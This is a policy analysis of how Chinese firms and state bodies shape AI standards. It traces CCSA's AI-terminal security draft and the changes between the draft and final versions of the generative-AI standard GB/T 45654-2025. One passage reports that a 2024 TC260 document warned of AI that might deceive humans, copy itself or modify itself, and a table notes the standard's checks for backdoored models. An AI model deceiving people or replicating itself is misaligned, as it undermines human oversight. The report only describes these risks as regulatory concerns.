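A company can propose a project, write the first draft, comment on someone else's draft or hold a committee post. Proposing a project lets it choose the subject. In April 2023 China Telecom, together with CAICT and two companies, proposed a sector standard for 5G core networks that connect to satellites. CCSA's August 2024 newsletter reported that the working group had passed the draft in July. Although China Telecom helped start the project and CCSA presented it as a response to industry's needs, the requirements include compliance with the state's rules on lawful interception, meaning official monitoring of communications.

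Whoever writes the first draft sets the definitions and the structure, and everyone else has to argue for changes. Commenting gives a company less influence, though many more companies can do it. A committee post, such as those China Telecom and Huawei hold in TC8, may help a company get a subject onto the agenda, but CCSA's newsletters contain no example of an officer doing so.

Companies can also supply material before a draft exists. In a January 2026 report on AI security governance, CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and China Unicom, among others, for their guidance and support. It said in the report that it had led the proposal for a sector standard on managing AI risks, and it cited companies' internal arrangements as good practice, including China Mobile's guidelines on AI security risks. If arrangements like these became requirements, the companies that already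 have them could comply at little cost. CAICT did not say that the standard draws on these arrangements.

The state can first influence standards when it decides which ones it wants. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with three other state bodies, divides AI standards into seven areas, including security and governance. It calls for more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026. In July 2025, MIIT/TC1 added its own guide for security governance standards.

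MIIT/TC1 can object early, during the coordinated preliminary review with TC602 that SESEC described, and the ministry can later refuse to approve a sector standard. Officials can also make a voluntary text hard to avoid by building it into their own procedures. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of the national standard, asks providers to assess their services against its requirements and submit the results when they file with the authorities.

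### The AI terminal standard

The best-documented case in CCSA is the 84th meeting of TC11 WG3, the working group on terminals in the committee for mobile internet applications and devices. The video company Kuaishou hosted the meeting in Yichang, Hubei province, on 15 April 2026. CAICT reported that device makers, chip designers, security firms, internet companies and operators discussed a draft sector standard on the security of AI terminals. CAICT's own CTTL Terminal Labs had written the draft.

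The draft covers the security of AI models, of agents, of the environment in which they run and of data. It sets basic requirements for terminals and adds more specific ones for AI that runs on the device itself:

- security during local fine-tuning, which means further training of a model on the device
- identity checks and access control for AI agents
- secure isolation of hardware accelerators, the chips that speed up AI calculations
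- protection of data throughout its life cycle
- compliance of the content that the AI generates

State bodies had taken up the subject before the meeting. The final TC260 standard of April 2025 contains a clause on models that run on devices. In October 2025 CCID, another research institute under MIIT, published a study of the risks of such models and proposed sector standards as one of several remedies. But companies had discussed AI terminals earlier, at TC11's June 2024 plenary. According to CCSA, speakers from Qualcomm, OPPO, Honor, vivo, Xiaomi, ZTE and Tencent, along with CAICT and China Mobile, covered the technology, the ways people interact with it and the industry around it. CCSA did not list security among the themes, so the talks are weak evidence that companies wanted a security standard.

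Honor, OPPO, vivo, ZTE, Apple, Samsung, Tencent, ByteDance's Douyin, Ant, Hisense Mobile and Haiweitong were among the companies that commented in Yichang. As CAICT summarised them, the comments mainly concerned five issues:

- the definitions of terms
- openness to different technical routes
- the balance between security requirements and user experience
- who is responsible for which security function
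- consistency with other standards

CAICT did not attribute any comment to a particular company, but some of the companies' interests are easy to guess. Some phone makers have reason to want the standard to allow several ways of isolating an accelerator, because requiring a single method could force them to redesign their hardware. The companies are more likely to have disagreed about responsibility. When an agent on a phone operates a payment app, the phone maker, the model's supplier and the app's owner may each want one of the others to check the user's identity. Apple and Samsung were present, so foreign manufacturers could at least state their views.

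All of this comes from the institute that wrote the draft, and it had an interest in describing the discussion as open and constructive. Neither the draft nor a later version appears to be public, so readers cannot tell which comments CAICT accepted. Once MIIT publishes the standard, anyone with a copy of the April draft could check whether, for instance, the published clause on accelerators allows more methods than the draft did.

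### What a certificate is worth

The wording of a requirement matters more to a company when its product can earn a certificate for meeting it. CCSA has a certification scheme for databases, which CAICT runs. CCSA reported that the ten companies certified by June 2025 had passed twelve verifications in total, and it invited other members to contact CAICT if they wanted a certificate.

The first certificate went to an information company of the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which reached level four of a standard on how well an organisation runs its databases. CCSA's deputy secretary-general presented it at an industry conference in July 2024. CCSA listed better products, a quick response to market demand and stronger consumer confidence among the scheme's aims.

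A company can show a graded certificate to customers who cannot easily judge a database themselves. A company that helped write the standard would know early what the test measures, and could have argued against requirements that its own product would fail. CCSA's newsletter did not list the ten companies or say whether any of them had helped draft the standard, so there is no evidence that this happened with the databases. The scheme covers vector databases, which AI systems use to find related text or images, but it is not an AI security scheme.

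CAICT has its own interest in how the standards are worded. After the Yichang meeting, it announced that it would improve the testing and evaluation system for AI terminals, and it gave a business contact for companies interested in evaluation. An institute that both drafts standards and tests products benefits from detailed, measurable requirements, and that interest may differ from those of both the ministry and the phone makers.

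### The draft and final versions of GB/T 45654-2025

Researchers can test for influence by listing the clauses that changed between a draft and its final version, judging whether each became stricter or looser, and then looking for a comment that asked for the change. The first two steps are possible for TC260's generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The public draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China appeared on TC260's website on 17 May 2024. The public could comment until 22 July, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). The final text followed in April 2025.

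| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text, April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Providers must assess the supply of chips, software, tools and computing power, especially its continuity | No such clause | Looser |
| Labelling data for safety training | Labelling rules must cover all 31 listed risks | Labelling rules "should" cover all 31 | Looser |
| Models on devices | No separate clause | Official activation, a module that screens output and keeps logs, and regular updates | Stricter |
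| Backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) | Providers must monitor inputs for backdoor attacks | Providers must also check the model itself regularly | Stricter |
| 90% pass rate for model outputs | In an appendix "for reference" | A requirement in the main text | Stricter in form, same figure |

According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that translated the documents, TC260 added the supply-chain clause between the forerunner's October 2023 draft and its February 2024 version. The clause was still in the May 2024 draft but was gone by April 2025. AI developers that depend on foreign chips had a clear reason to oppose it, because US export controls make it hard for them to promise a continuous supply. But officials may have removed it because they preferred to deal with chip supply elsewhere. The drafter lists do not show why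 it was removed. Eleven companies, including Huawei Cloud and the chip maker Enflame, are listed as drafters of both the February 2024 document, which had the clause, and the final standard, which does not.

The wording on data labelling changed only slightly, but the change could save a company a lot of work. The official Chinese text uses *yi* (宜, "should") where the rest of the clause uses *ying* (应, "shall"), and the testing appendix makes coverage of all 31 risks optional. A company may have complained about the cost, but an institute could equally have pointed out that some of the 31 categories hardly matter for some services.

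The clause on devices, by contrast, adds to companies' duties. The device makers OPPO and Lenovo are among the drafters of the final standard but not of the February 2024 document. They may have joined to make an unwelcome rule workable, or the committee may have wanted the rule and invited companies that understood the hardware. The wording leaves manufacturers some room, since a device can either upload its security logs or just let someone export them locally. The backdoor checks could create business for security vendors such as 360 and Sangfor, which were also new to the list of drafters. That gives them a motive, but it does not show that they proposed the checks.

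Some changes are hard to call stricter or looser. The draft required providers to check data for intellectual property infringement before training and exclude any data in which they found it. The final text replaces that check with a general duty not to infringe, which is broader but harder to inspect. CSET nevertheless judged the final version more detailed on keeping copyrighted works used without permission out of training data.

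In February 2024 TC260 also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It warned of AI that people could use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This passage had disappeared before the public draft, and neither version of the national standard includes it. Companies had little to gain from its removal because it set no test that a provider could fail. An editor may simply have thought it didn't belong in a list of checkable requirements.

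A table of comments with the committee's answer to each would make the third step possible, but none appears to be public. The draft also leaves the space for its drafters' names blank. Even a full table would not show any influence companies had before May 2024. For example, the 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content in data sources is in the February 2024 document, the draft and the final standard, so comparing the versions cannot show who first suggested it.

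### Rules for their own products, or expertise for the state?

The companies may write rules to suit what they sell. The clearest example is outside AI, in an ITU standard on fast charging for mobile devices that CAICT led and wrote with Huawei, OPPO and vivo. Its section on best practice recommends a Chinese charging scheme as the only example, which CCSA reported with some pride. The recommendation is not binding, however, and the standard could serve consumers, who had long been annoyed by incompatible chargers, as well as the companies' own sales.

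This reading fits the AI terminal draft less well. The companies in Yichang included direct competitors, who would have objected to a rule written around another phone maker's design. Competitors are more likely to agree on a permissive text than on one that favours a single product, and the call for openness to different technical routes is consistent with this. A permissive text would still suit the companies as a group, but it might weaken security.

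On the other reading, companies supply technical knowledge for aims the state has already set. MIIT's 2024 guidelines tell standards bodies to persist in "making enterprises the mainstay", but within a plan that fixes the subjects and number of standards in advance. Guidelines only state an intention, so the two versions of GB/T 45654-2025 are better evidence. The list of 31 risks did not change during the consultation. It begins with incitement to subvert state power and also covers discrimination, commercial violations and harm to individuals. CSET described the draft as concerned mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Most of the changes concerned how providers must guard against the risks. Companies may never have challenged the list, though, since Chinese law already obliged them to control much of this content.

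CAICT's complaints also support the second reading. In its January 2026 report, CAICT regretted that China had no arrangement for leading companies to head the work on security benchmarks, with smaller ones joining in. CAICT, a state institute, would hardly ask companies to lead if it feared they were taking over the rules. Company engineers also know more than officials about turning abstract principles into practical measures, which CAICT wrote is hard for model developers.

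The second reading explains the aims of AI security standards better, but the first may still explain some of the detail. A company that cannot remove a risk from the list can try to make the required safeguard cheaper or closer to what it already does. It may not need to change the text if enforcement is weak. CSET questioned how far anyone could enforce the stricter parts of the final standard, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

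The supply-chain clause was dropped, although it served a major aim of the Chinese state, a secure supply of chips. If companies could influence only the methods, the clause should have survived. Either the companies won on a point that mattered to the state, or officials decided that a standard for chatbot providers was the wrong place to pursue that aim.
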